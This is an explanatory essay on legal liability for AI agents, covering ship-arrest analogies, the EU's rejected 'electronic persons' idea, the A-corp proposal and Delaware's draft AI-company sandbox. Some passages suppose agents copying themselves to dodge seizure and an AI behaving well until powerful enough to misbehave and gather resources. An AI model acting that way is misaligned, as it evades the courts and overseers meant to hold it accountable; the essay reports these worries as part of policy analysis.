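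A simpler solution is to require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues think this would not be enough, because sponsors die, hide, or argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. They expect cases with no identifiable sponsor to be common. How common they are depends partly on whether cloud companies are allowed to serve agents that have no identifiable sponsor. If the companies had to refuse, keeping those agents running would be much harder.

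### What a court could seize

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software. Some parts of an agent would be easier for a court to hold than others.

- Accounts. A bank can freeze an agent's account on a court's order, as it would for any debtor. Cryptocurrency is harder, since whoever has the private key can move it within minutes. If only the agent has the key, the court would need access to the machine that stores it.
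- Keys. Agents use digital keys to log in, prove who they are and sign transactions. The companies that issue access keys can cancel them. The DeepMind researchers suggest that institutions give an agent its own identity key only after considering whether it could pay for damage, and that they be able to revoke it. This is the closest match to holding a ship in port, because the agent still exists but cannot do business.
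- Compute. A court can order a cloud company to stop the agent's servers and preserve its files and memory. This works only if the company is within the court's reach and the agent has no copy running elsewhere.
- Weights. These are the numbers that a model learned in training, and they are usually the wrong target. Many agents rent access to a developer's model, so seizing the weights would cut off all the developer's other customers. If the weights are public, anyone can download them again.
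- Registration. If agents needed a certificate to do business, a court could seize that. Leibo and colleagues describe the registered title as the asset a creditor would take.

An agent is more than its model, so the weights matter less than they might seem to. Leibo and colleagues define an agent as the history of its interactions plus its data, tools and connecting code. They would hold that combination accountable separately from the underlying model, which is expensive to train and comes from one of a few identifiable developers.

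Selling the bundle would be difficult. An arrested ship can carry cargo for its buyer the next week, but the buyer of an arrested agent might get customer records that it has no right to use and code that competitors can write cheaply. In most cases, only the money would be worth taking.

Arrest also pressures a shipowner to post security, because the owner wants the ship back. An ownerless agent may have nobody to post it. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that AIs with property would have something to lose, so the law could deter them as it deters people and companies. This might work on an agent built to protect its funds, but such an agent might also move them before the court acts. It could also copy itself and get new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes an indebted company and opens another.

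### A $2 million ship and a $20,000 agent

Suppose a ship worth $2 million negligently sinks a fishing boat, and the boat's owner loses $1.5 million. The boat's owner gets a lien on the ship at the moment of the collision. A month later the shipowner sells the ship to a buyer who knows nothing about the lien. When the ship next enters a port where the court will enforce the lien, the boat's owner has it arrested. The buyer will probably guarantee the $1.5 million to avoid losing a $2 million ship, then try to recover the money from the seller. If nobody appears, the court sells the ship. Even if the sale brings in only $1.6 million and the process costs $100,000, the boat's owner gets the full $1.5 million.

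Suppose an ownerless agent books freight for small traders and keeps $20,000 to pay for its servers. It wrongly cancels a season of shipments, costing a wholesaler $1.5 million. Suppose also that the court finds the agent at once and freezes all its money, and that the case costs only $15,000.

| | Ship | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's loss | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Value before arrest | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
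| Raised by sale or seizure | $1,600,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the process | $100,000 | $15,000 |
| Left for the victim | $1,500,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of loss recovered | 100% | 0.3% |

The wholesaler would probably not bother to sue. The example overstates what a claimant can always recover from a ship, since a collision can also sink the ship that caused it, and many countries let owners limit what they pay. It may also understate what a claimant could recover from some agents. An agent that trades securities could hold millions, and a lien on its account would be worth having. But an agent can do a lot of damage without holding much money, while a ship big enough to do serious damage is usually valuable.

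Leibo and colleagues would deal with this by requiring some agents to have registered capital or insurance. They call the fund a "digital peculium", after the money a Roman slave owner could set aside for a slave to trade with, which capped the owner's liability. Requiring a $1.5 million deposit would rule out most small agents, but insurance is cheaper. If the chance of a $1.5 million loss is one in a thousand each year, the expected loss is $1,500 a year, and an agent with $20,000 could pay a premium somewhat above that. The victim would then collect from the insurer, and arrest would be useful mainly for stopping the agent from doing more harm.

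### The underwater robot that was not a ship

An Australian case shows how narrowly courts can read the power to arrest. In the Federal Court's *Guardian Offshore AU Pty Ltd v Saab Seaeye Leopard 1702* (2020), a company had a claim against a diving contractor that used two underwater robots. The robots were remotely operated vehicles about two meters long, which two pilots steered by cable from a ship. According to *of ships and sea rovers* (2020), a comment on the case from the shipping law institute IISTL, such machines can be valuable enough for creditors to want the right to arrest them.

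The marshal fixed the warrant to the frame of one robot in Western Australia. The contractor's lawyers objected that the warrant named number 1702 but the marshal had arrested number 1704. A tarpaulin had covered the robot's number. The judge, Craig Colvin, relied on a company director's evidence that 1702 had worked on the claimant's ship and then gone to West Africa, while 1704 was in for repairs. He excused the mistake in the name because both sides had understood that the suit covered both robots.

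The arrest failed anyway. The claimant had seized robot 1704 in place of the one that had been on its ship, which Australian law allows only if the party that owes the debt owns the substitute. Robot 1704 belonged to a different company with the same sole director. The judge also ruled that neither robot was a ship, so the court had no power to hear the case. Water flowed through the robot's frame instead of holding it up, and the robot would sink without its cable. It could move only 150 meters from the frame that lowered it, and it traveled between jobs as cargo. The judge added that it was small, unregistered and unable to leave the country under its own power. The claimant had to pay the costs.

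If an underwater robot is not enough like a ship, a court is unlikely to count software as one, so a legislature would have to create the power to arrest agents. One of the judge's reasons would count in favor of doing so. Courts can arrest ships because ships can sail away from their creditors, which the robot could not do. An AI agent can leave even faster than a ship, by moving to a server in another country.

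The mix-up over the numbers would be much worse with agents. The judge settled the dispute over two similar robots by tracing where each had physically been. Two copies of an agent can be identical, and either can run anywhere, so a court would need a registration number and reliable logs to know that it had frozen the right one. The ownership point also applies to agents. A victim might want to seize a richer agent that belongs to the same operator, and the operator could prevent this by putting each agent in a separate company.

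### Arresting a thing does not make it a person

A court may be able to arrest an AI agent without treating it as a legal person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) argues that in rem suits, which are brought against property itself, treat ships and goods as objects. The US government has brought such suits against 422 casks of wine and, in 1941, against packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness", and no one concluded that the powders had legal rights. These suits let a court deal with property whose owner is unknown or absent, and the judgment binds everyone with an interest in the property.

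This describes the English view of arrest better than the American one, under which a ship can be liable when its owner is not. But even American courts did not give ships the rights that people and companies have. Cremean, who supports the wider liability, still calls the ship's personhood a fiction.

Some of the disagreement with Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind is about words. They think of personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, and they borrow mainly the duties from the ship. Someone who rejects AI personhood could accept the same power to freeze an agent's accounts and cancel its keys, but call the agent property.

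The agent in their story may not be ownerless either. When a person dies, her property, including software and the money it has earned for her, ordinarily passes to her heirs, or to the state if she has none. The heirs may not know the agent exists, but a court hearing a case in rem could still freeze the money, give them notice and a chance to claim it, and pay the victim, without having to decide that the agent owned anything.

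## The European Union's proposal for electronic persons

American courts have held ships liable without giving them the rights of a person. In 2017 the European Parliament considered whether the law should go further and make some machines legal persons, the best-known case of a major legislature taking up the idea. The Parliament's resolution made no law. Because the Parliament cannot introduce a bill itself, it asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study the options and then draft one.

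### What the Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which members adopted on February 16, contains four main ideas for dealing with robots that cause harm:

- A register. The EU would register certain categories of advanced robots, perhaps through a new agency for robotics and AI.
- Compulsory insurance. Producers or owners would insure their robots, as car owners insure cars. Car insurance covers human mistakes on the road, while this insurance would cover everyone in the chain, including the manufacturer and the programmer.
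- A compensation fund. It would pay victims when no insurance did. The Parliament also suggested that manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund could get limited liability in return. Anyone dealing with a robot could look up its registration number and see who had contributed and how much the fund would pay for damage to property.
- Electronic persons. Under paragraph 59(f), the most sophisticated robots could "in the long run" become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal with other people independently.

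The Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" these options. For the time being, it wrote, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". An ethics charter annexed to the resolution included model licenses, but these were for the people who design and use robots.

The Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so it would have covered a delivery robot but not the chatbot Emilie.

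### The gap that electronic persons would fill

Suppose a delivery robot learns a shortcut across a cycle path and injures a cyclist. The owner did not tell it to go that way and could not have foreseen it, so a court may not find the owner negligent. The manufacturer replies that the robot had no defect when it left the factory. The EU's 1985 product liability directive would require the cyclist to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The Parliament argued that such rules would fail victims as robots learned from their own experience and behaved in ways nobody had predicted. It also considered contract law unprepared for machines that choose a trading partner, negotiate terms and conclude the deal.

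Supporters of personhood wanted the robot itself to pay in such cases. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, argued that robots should have a legal personality "like companies have" (Delcker, 2018, *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*). Under one version, a robot would pay into compulsory insurance out of the wealth it accumulated. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who wrote the Parliament's report, credited two legal experts with the idea that personality could raise money for victims when a robot's autonomy left nobody liable (Leaders League, 2018, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*).

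The argument combines two problems. Sometimes the robot's maker and owner are known but did nothing wrong, and sometimes they cannot be found. A legislature can solve the first problem through strict liability, which makes the owner or maker pay without proof of fault. The Parliament acknowledged in the same resolution that this was possible under existing law. A register solves much of the second problem, and neither solution requires the robot to be a person.

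Many members were skeptical from the start. In the debate the day before the vote, transcribed in the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), Dita Charanzová dismissed electronic persons as "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas objected that shifting all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers would make their users passive. Delvaux herself told Delcker that she was not sure the idea was good and had mainly wanted to start a public debate. She preferred to make whoever was best placed to prevent the risk liable, and to add compulsory insurance.

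### The open letter

In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives, urged the Commission to reject paragraph 59(f). Nathalie Nevejans, a French law professor, led the effort. The signatories wanted European rules for robots but called an electronic "person" "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", according to Euronews (2018).

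Critics of the proposal thought the Parliament had wrongly assumed that victims could never prove who was liable, and that it had overrated the robots of the day under the influence of science fiction. The criticism about overrating robots is weaker now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. The criticism about liability has held up better, because even a very capable agent usually has a developer and a deployer.

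The letter, which UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduced when it had 220 signatories, then rejected three existing models of legal status.

The signatories first objected to treating a robot as a natural person, meaning a human being. A robot with that status would have human rights, such as the rights to dignity and citizenship, which would conflict with the EU's own charter of rights. The signatories were right about this, but the Parliament had not proposed that status. Delvaux had compared electronic personality to the legal personality of a company and insisted that a robot "is and will remain a machine".

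The signatories' more serious argument was that a company, unlike a robot, has people who represent and direct it. But a court can deal with a defendant that no human represents. When a ship is arrested and no owner appears, for example, the court can sell the ship. A legislature could also require every electronic person to have a human representative. Still, somebody must answer lawsuits, sign contracts and pay insurance premiums. If people do this, giving the robot legal personality adds little. If the robot does it, the law has to trust the robot with money, as later proposals for AI-run companies would.

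The last model was the trust, in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. The signatories called trusts complicated and said that a human trustee would still have to manage the robot. But a trustee who holds the money and can be sued would be an advantage for an injured cyclist. The signatories' stronger objection was that a trust would not settle liability, because a court would still need a rule for when the robot's conduct entitles a victim to payment.

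So the letter did not prove that electronic personality was legally impossible. Its signatories had a better argument when they warned that manufacturers would benefit from it. Nevejans told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the letter, called the idea a "slimy way" for them to escape it. Delvaux conceded that critics feared companies would take bigger risks. But the Parliament's offer of limited liability to anyone who paid into a fund carried the same danger, and it would not have required any robot to be a person.

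### The expert group's answer

The Commission asked an independent group of lawyers, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, to examine liability for new technologies. The group's report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes.

The experts accepted that legal personality comes in many forms and could in theory consist only of duties. A person with only duties would be useless to victims, though, because it would have no money to pay damages. Somebody would have to give the electronic person funds, and those funds would in effect cap what victims could recover. Victims would then try to reach the people behind it, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil", after the way courts sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts. If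 the machine earned its own money, legislators would have to decide how it could own property and make contracts.

The experts illustrated this with a fully autonomous car that is itself liable for accidents. If the car has too little money or insurance, its victims will seek compensation from whoever benefits from operating it. If it has enough to pay what existing law would provide, the victims are no better off, and the car's legal personality is "a mere formality".

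This argument is strong when a responsible person exists and can be found. The experts wrote that harm from autonomous technology can "generally" be traced to risks attributable to existing persons, and that new laws aimed at individuals should cover the exceptions. Leibo and colleagues have since based their case for AI personhood on such exceptions, including an agent that keeps running after its owner dies. The expert group proposed a compensation fund for victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect.

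In place of personhood, the experts recommended several changes to the law:

- Whoever controls a risky technology and benefits from it, the operator, should be strictly liable. A car's owner may be one operator and the company that continually updates its software another, and the one with more control over the risk should pay.
- A business that uses an autonomous system in place of a human helper should answer for it as it would for the helper.
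- Producers should build in logging where records would be essential evidence. If the records are missing, courts should presume whatever the victim would have used them to prove, unless the defendant can show otherwise.
- Insurance should be compulsory where harm is likely to be frequent or severe and the operator may be unable to pay.

Strict liability would do little for most victims of software agents. The experts meant it mainly for machines that move through public places, such as cars and drones, and noted that it rarely covers purely financial loss. If a freight-booking agent wrongly cancelled a wholesaler's shipments, the wholesaler would have to rely on a contract, on proof of fault or on the rule about human helpers. The experts also limited their conclusion to liability and took no position on whether, for example, an AI could sit on a company's board.

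### The Parliament changes its mind

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted the experts' position in a resolution, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because harm is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Even if nobody could trace a harmful act to a particular human decision, the law could still hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

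The Parliament attached a draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. For other systems, courts would have presumed that the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had taken due care. If a system had several operators, each would have owed the victim the full amount, and they could have settled their shares among themselves. The draft covered "physical or virtual" activities, so it would have reached software agents that the 2017 definition left out. The Parliament opposed a publicly funded EU compensation scheme.

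Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) criticized the reversal in *Refusing to Award Legal Personality to AI*, arguing that the Parliament was wrong to refuse AI legal personality. They describe a choice between writing new law and patching existing legal tools. The EU has mostly done the latter.

### The laws that followed

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems much like products. It places duties on providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and on deployers. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. The Act has no rules on who compensates victims.

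The new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product, so a victim does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A maker can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the maker still controls the system through updates. Courts can presume a defect when the maker withholds evidence or when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. This would help the cyclist considerably. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss.

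A third law, the AI Liability Directive, was meant to help victims who sue for negligence. The Commission proposed it in 2022, and it would have allowed courts to presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Civil society groups argued in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) that the withdrawal left legal gaps, and they asked for new rules to make compensation simpler for victims to obtain. The wholesaler's claim against the operator of a freight agent still depends on national law.

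### How the AI Act treats agents

The AI Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission has confirmed that the Act covers agents, according to the law firm ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). An agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface, which makes it an AI system under the Act. The company that built the model may have extra duties, because the model's autonomy and use of tools can count toward classifying it as a systemic risk. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary in *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*.

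Since August 2, 2026, interactive AI systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* explains that the rule does not apply to an agent that talks only to other machines. A chatbot like Emilie would have to disclose that it is AI, but this alone would not stop it from claiming a medical degree.

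The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses do not start until December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A company that turns someone else's general-purpose agent into a high-risk one, for example by using it to screen job applicants, takes on the provider's duties.

In every case the duty belongs to a company. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

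### What remains of the 2017 package

Much of the package has survived in some form, although the EU has not adopted compulsory insurance for AI.

| Idea in 2017 | EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Register of advanced robots | A database of high-risk AI systems, with most entries due when the high-risk duties start |
| "Black box" recording a robot's decisions | Logging duties for high-risk systems |
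| Compulsory insurance | No general requirement for AI, though driverless cars need motor insurance |
| Compensation fund | Countries may set up schemes for victims of defective products who have no solvent defendant to sue |
| Limited liability for those who pay into a fund | Not adopted, and makers cannot use contracts to limit their liability for defective products |
| Electronic persons | Not adopted |

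The register changed the most. The Parliament wanted each robot's registration number to link to the money that would cover its liabilities, whereas the AI Act's database lists systems and their providers. A trader cannot use the database to find out whether a particular running copy of an agent is insured, or who would pay if that copy broke a contract.

The EU could add that information or require the insurance. Every car in Europe has a registration number and compulsory insurance, and a fund pays when the driver is uninsured or cannot be found, yet no one treats a car as a legal person. The same arrangement could work for agents if cloud companies, banks or trading platforms refused to deal with unregistered ones.

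The part of the 2017 package that requires personhood is letting an agent own money and make contracts for itself. For now, when an agent concludes a deal in Europe, the parties are the people or companies it acts for. To be a party itself, an agent would need its own legal entity, and the easiest one to obtain is a company.

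## Giving the agent a company that holds its license

A founder forms a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware by filing a short certificate with the company's name and the name and address of someone who accepts legal papers for it. The certificate does not have to name the owners. The LLC can open a bank account, apply for a license and be sued in its own name. An AI agent that ran such a company would have much of what the European Parliament imagined for electronic persons, without any legislature having to decide that a machine can be a person.

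### How companies became legal persons

Companies once needed a charter to exist, and the English crown, and later American legislatures, granted charters one at a time, often for a stated purpose such as running a college or building a bridge. In the Dartmouth College case of 1819, Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". During the nineteenth century the states passed general laws that let anyone who filed the right papers form a company, which turned the charter from something close to a license into a registration.

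Property, debts and licenses belong to the company, so they stay in place even if every owner and employee leaves. Courts also hold companies responsible for what their people do. In 1909, for example, the US Supreme Court upheld a railroad's criminal conviction for illegal rebates its employees had paid. Owners usually lose no more than they put in, a rule known as the liability shield, but courts can make them pay more if they use the company for fraud or leave it with too little money.

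The state can also end a company. A Delaware corporation's charter becomes void after a year of unpaid franchise tax. The attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. The company then has to settle its debts before the owners take what is left.

A company that holds a license usually still needs a qualified human. Most states, for example, require an insurance agency to name a licensed person who is responsible for its compliance. An AI agent's company would face the same rules unless the state changed or waived them.

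### Could an algorithm already run a company?

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that existing law lets software control an LLC. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but it leaves most of an LLC's rules to the operating agreement, a private contract between the company and its owners. Someone could form an LLC as its only owner, write an agreement that binds it to a program's decisions, and then withdraw. If the state's law let the company continue without an owner, the program would control its money and contracts.

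Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, replied in 2018 that algorithm-run companies would be useful mostly for crime, and that they could move to whichever country or state regulated them least. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib count him among those who want to ban such companies. They think a company designed for AI would instead help prevent crime, because it would show who owns each agent and what money a court could reach.

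Agents have begun to do managers' work. An agent called Luna has run a small shop in San Francisco since April 2026, setting prices and hiring staff, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call their company an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People own it and AIs run it. They want it to tie each AI's actions to a human and to let the law tell one AI actor from another, which they call thin and thick identity. It has four main parts:

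- Owners: the founders must disclose who owns the A-corp. A change of owner takes effect only when someone records it publicly, as with land.
- Manager: the owners give an AI a master digital key. With it, the AI can spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
- Certificate: every act must carry a digital certificate that identifies the company. Without it, the company has done nothing in the eyes of the law.
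- Tokens: the manager can give other AIs limited keys, and can cancel them.

In the paper's example, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude holds the master key of "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" and makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. One copy's token lets it view the network settings but not change them, and another's lets it spend up to $100. A shop dealing with the second copy checks its token and does not need to know which copy it is. Each token leaves a record, so an investigator can trace a bad purchase through the master key to the owner.

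An ordinary employer can sometimes escape liability by arguing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not. Anything an AI did with the company's certificate would count as the company's act, even if the manager had trusted the wrong AI. This would help victims, who would not have to work out what happened inside the company. But the rule seems to apply even when the keys are stolen, which is harder on owners than American ship law, under which a thief's negligence does not bind the ship.

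### The registry as a licensing system

The proposal's public registry comes closest to a license in the agent's own name. It would list each A-corp, its owners and its public keys, so that anyone could check a credential in a fraction of a second. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in much the same way, billions of times a day.

The registry could also list what each agent may do. Suppose an entry lets an agent trade one class of assets but not another, commit the company to no more than $10,000, and operate in one market until the end of June. If the agent tries to sign a $12,000 contract, the other party's software rejects the credential. People dealing with a human employee often have to guess at such limits, because they may appear only in private documents.

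Most of these entries are not licenses, though they resemble a scope of practice. Arbel and colleagues describe them as authority that the company gives its own agents, whereas a license comes from a regulator. The registry could also hold licenses. An insurance commissioner could add an entry that lets one A-corp sell insurance to trucking firms, and could delete it after misconduct. Every customer whose software checked the registry would then turn the A-corp away. Arbel and colleagues do say that the law should grant and deny licenses to AIs themselves, and that voters could tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record. But in their licensing example, where regulators control agents in cybersecurity, finance or medicine, the license goes to the firm that provides the agent.

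Even a license in the A-corp's name would belong to the company rather than the agent. The owner or the managing AI could replace the underlying model and keep the license, unless the regulator required a new test.

The paper predicts that customers will prefer registered agents, but that this will not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, for example, never chose to deal with it. Some agents will lie about who they are, some buyers and sellers want anonymity, and others would rather not pay to check. The paper therefore calls for laws requiring agents that take significant economic actions to register, and businesses to check their credentials, as banks check customers. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents would lose access to banks and payment systems. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such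 as finance, healthcare and driving.

They compare the credential to a credit card, which lets a shop confirm that the payment is good while only the bank knows the cardholder. Publicly recording ownership would weaken that privacy, since a shop could look up the owner. Legislators would have to choose between privacy and easy tracing.

State company registries could handle the registration, although the authors see advantages in a national one. They cite Wyoming and Tennessee as precedents, since both states already recognize organizations that run on blockchain software. They would not use a blockchain themselves, because many blockchain systems are designed to be anonymous and to work without the state.

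### Objections to the A-corp

The A-corp proposal relies on Salib and Goldstein's argument that AIs with property would have something to lose. Arbel and colleagues argue that the threat of loss can work even if software fears nothing, because an agent cannot pursue any goal without money and computing power, and a court can take both. Agents that ignore this would waste their companies' assets and go out of business. This argument is reasonable for agents that plan well over long periods, but weaker for a badly designed agent that does its damage before it runs out of money.

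Safety researchers also worry that an AI might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and an A-corp would help it gather resources. The authors answer that an AI intent on gathering resources would do so anyway, less visibly, and that a lawful way to prosper makes rebellion less attractive. Other A-corps that profit from trade would also have reason to resist a rogue one. The authors admit in a footnote that the human owner can take all the money as dividends and close the company, so the AI has something to lose only if the owner leaves it something. They think the owner of a profitable A-corp might let its AIs spend part of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

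The last objection they consider is that successful A-corps could come to control much of the economy. They answer that the gains from automation will go to someone anyway, perhaps to a few AI developers, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the revenue. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors. This assumes that A-corps would not use their wealth to influence voters.

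The replies do not address a single catastrophic act. An A-corp that stood to gain more from such an act than its assets were worth would have little reason to hold back, because a court could take only what the company owned.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware has gone further than any other state toward creating a type of company for AI agents. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules.

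A state committee on AI spent about a year on the idea. The principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at Richards, Layton and Finger, according to Spotlight Delaware. Norm Ai, which sells AI software for legal compliance, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. Norm Ai's chief executive and Delaware's Secretary of State presented the plan together in July (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). They argue that AI agents will trade whether or not the law allows it, and that if they have no legal home in the United States, the business will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

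Both partners have an interest in the outcome. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez would run the sandbox she helped design. The state earns more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, from companies registered there, and she has said that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that her department would not say whether it pays Norm Ai.

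The draft had not reached the legislature when Quinn's article appeared on November 19. Lawmakers are expected to consider it after they return in January 2027. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents in an October 26 letter. The inquiry may not last, since the Democrat Robert Garcia is the committee's incoming chair (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*).

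### How an AIC would work

The sandbox committee would have ten voting members: the Secretary of State as chair, the attorney general, the chief justice, the chair of the state's AI Commission, two lawyers, two people with AI experience, and two people whom the Secretary of State chooses. Four legislators would attend without a vote. Each product would need its own application, which the committee would normally decide on within 30 days.

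The applicant has to show that it understands its product and can monitor it, shut it down and protect customers if it fails, but nobody examines the agent itself. The applicant only swears that it can "terminate" the agent when the trial ends or the state withdraws approval, and describes its emergency measures. A regulator who wanted proof that the shutdown works would have to ask for a demonstration under the committee's general power to set conditions.

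An approved AIC would follow these rules:

- One owner. An AIC has a single "member", which cannot be another AIC. The company chapter allows a human member, but the sandbox admits only organizations, so during the trial every AIC would belong to a Delaware company or similar entity.
- An AI manager. The agent runs the business and must document every action in a signed record. If the AIC loses its agent, the owner runs it and must appoint a new one within 30 days.
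- Capital. The Secretary of State sets a minimum. The AIC must hold at least that much in cash or similar assets, and its total assets must exceed its debts by more than the minimum. The owner has to top it up, and creditors can enforce this duty.
- Disclosure. Before dealing with a customer, the AIC gives its owner's name and registration number, says when the trial ends and explains how to complain. It also states that Delaware does not endorse the product.
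- Purpose. An AIC may do any lawful business except banking, within the purpose stated in its formation papers.

Lawsuits often depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft would have courts presume that the agent knew whatever it could derive from its data and training, and that it intended its actions and their foreseeable consequences. These presumptions could help victims considerably, and a legislature could adopt them without creating AI companies.

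Under the draft, only the owner may start a lawsuit in the company's name, so the agent would have less power than some descriptions suggest. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, for example, write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction".

The people behind an agent are harder to find with an AIC than with an A-corp. An A-corp's human owners are on record, but an AIC's formation papers name its owner, which may be an LLC whose owners the public cannot see. The AIC also has no certificate that customers could check before each transaction, only a registration number.

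The owner does not have to pay the AIC's debts if it funds the company adequately, keeps it within its purpose, and does not use it for fraud or a willful violation of law. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that this shield is the incentive to join. Patibanda-Sanchez has said, "We're not trying to shield liability", and that the aim is to decide where liability lands. The draft does both, making the AIC a clear defendant and usually removing the owner as one. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies.

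### How the state could close an AIC

The Delaware General Assembly draft gives several people the power to end an AIC, and only some of their decisions can be challenged in court.

| Who ends it | Grounds | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that the owner has broken or is about to break the law or the sandbox's rules, gone beyond the approved purpose, or harmed the state or its residents | To the sandbox committee |
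| Sandbox committee | Grounds that include any it adds by rule | None |
| Court of Chancery, at the request of a creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general | For example, no agent for 30 days, too little capital, or unlawful activity | To the Delaware Supreme Court |
| The owner | Any | Not needed |
| Nobody (automatic) | The owner dissolves or goes bankrupt | Not applicable |

The Secretary of State can act without waiting for harm or a hearing. But an owner who unfairly loses its place cannot appeal to a court, though a court might still hear a constitutional claim. The chief justice's seat on the committee is also awkward, because the Court of Chancery would hear disputes over an AIC's transactions and appeals would go to the Supreme Court, whose chief justice could have voted to admit the company.

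The automatic rule closes the gap in Bayern's argument. An AIC without an owner has to wind up, so it could not lawfully become the ownerless agent that Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind worry about. But dissolution might not stop the agent immediately, because a company that is winding up may keep trading for a reasonable time to get the best price for its assets.

The sandbox is also temporary. Each trial must finish within 24 months of registration, the sandbox closes 30 months after it opens, and the law expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC permanent if the sandbox goes well.

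### A waiver in place of a license

The draft lets the state excuse applicants from its licensing laws. An applicant lists the statutes, regulations and licenses it wants to avoid, and the committee can grant some or all of the exemptions. The agency in charge of a rule can veto an exemption from it. Criminal law, consumer protection law and liability for damages still apply.

Suppose an AIC wants to sell insurance to trucking companies. Under the draft, the insurance department could agree that no license is necessary, rather than test and license the agent. The committee could attach conditions, as Utah did when it let Doctronic's chatbot renew prescriptions, but the draft does not require a skill test or a period of human review. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI committee, told Spotlight Delaware that he cannot foresee which rules applicants will ask to be exempt from. The department's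 veto is therefore the main protection for customers.

Those customers would apparently all be organizations. The draft allows trials only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would keep an AIC from running a shop like Luna's or treating patients. That limit would also make the sandbox a poor test of licenses meant mainly to protect the public.

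Customers would have trouble checking an AIC's record. Under the draft, the applications and reports that companies send to the state are not public records, and the owner may not publish the results of a state investigation unless the law requires it. Officials can share the records with other agencies, and the committee must publish a final report within six months of the last trial. Until then, a customer deciding whether to trust an AIC could confirm its registration but might not learn of earlier complaints.

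The draft grants even the exemption to the applicant, meaning the company that owns the AIC, and not to the agent. It does not say that the AIC, which is legally a separate company, is also exempt, although the drafters presumably intended that.

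## Keeping the license with the people and companies behind the agent

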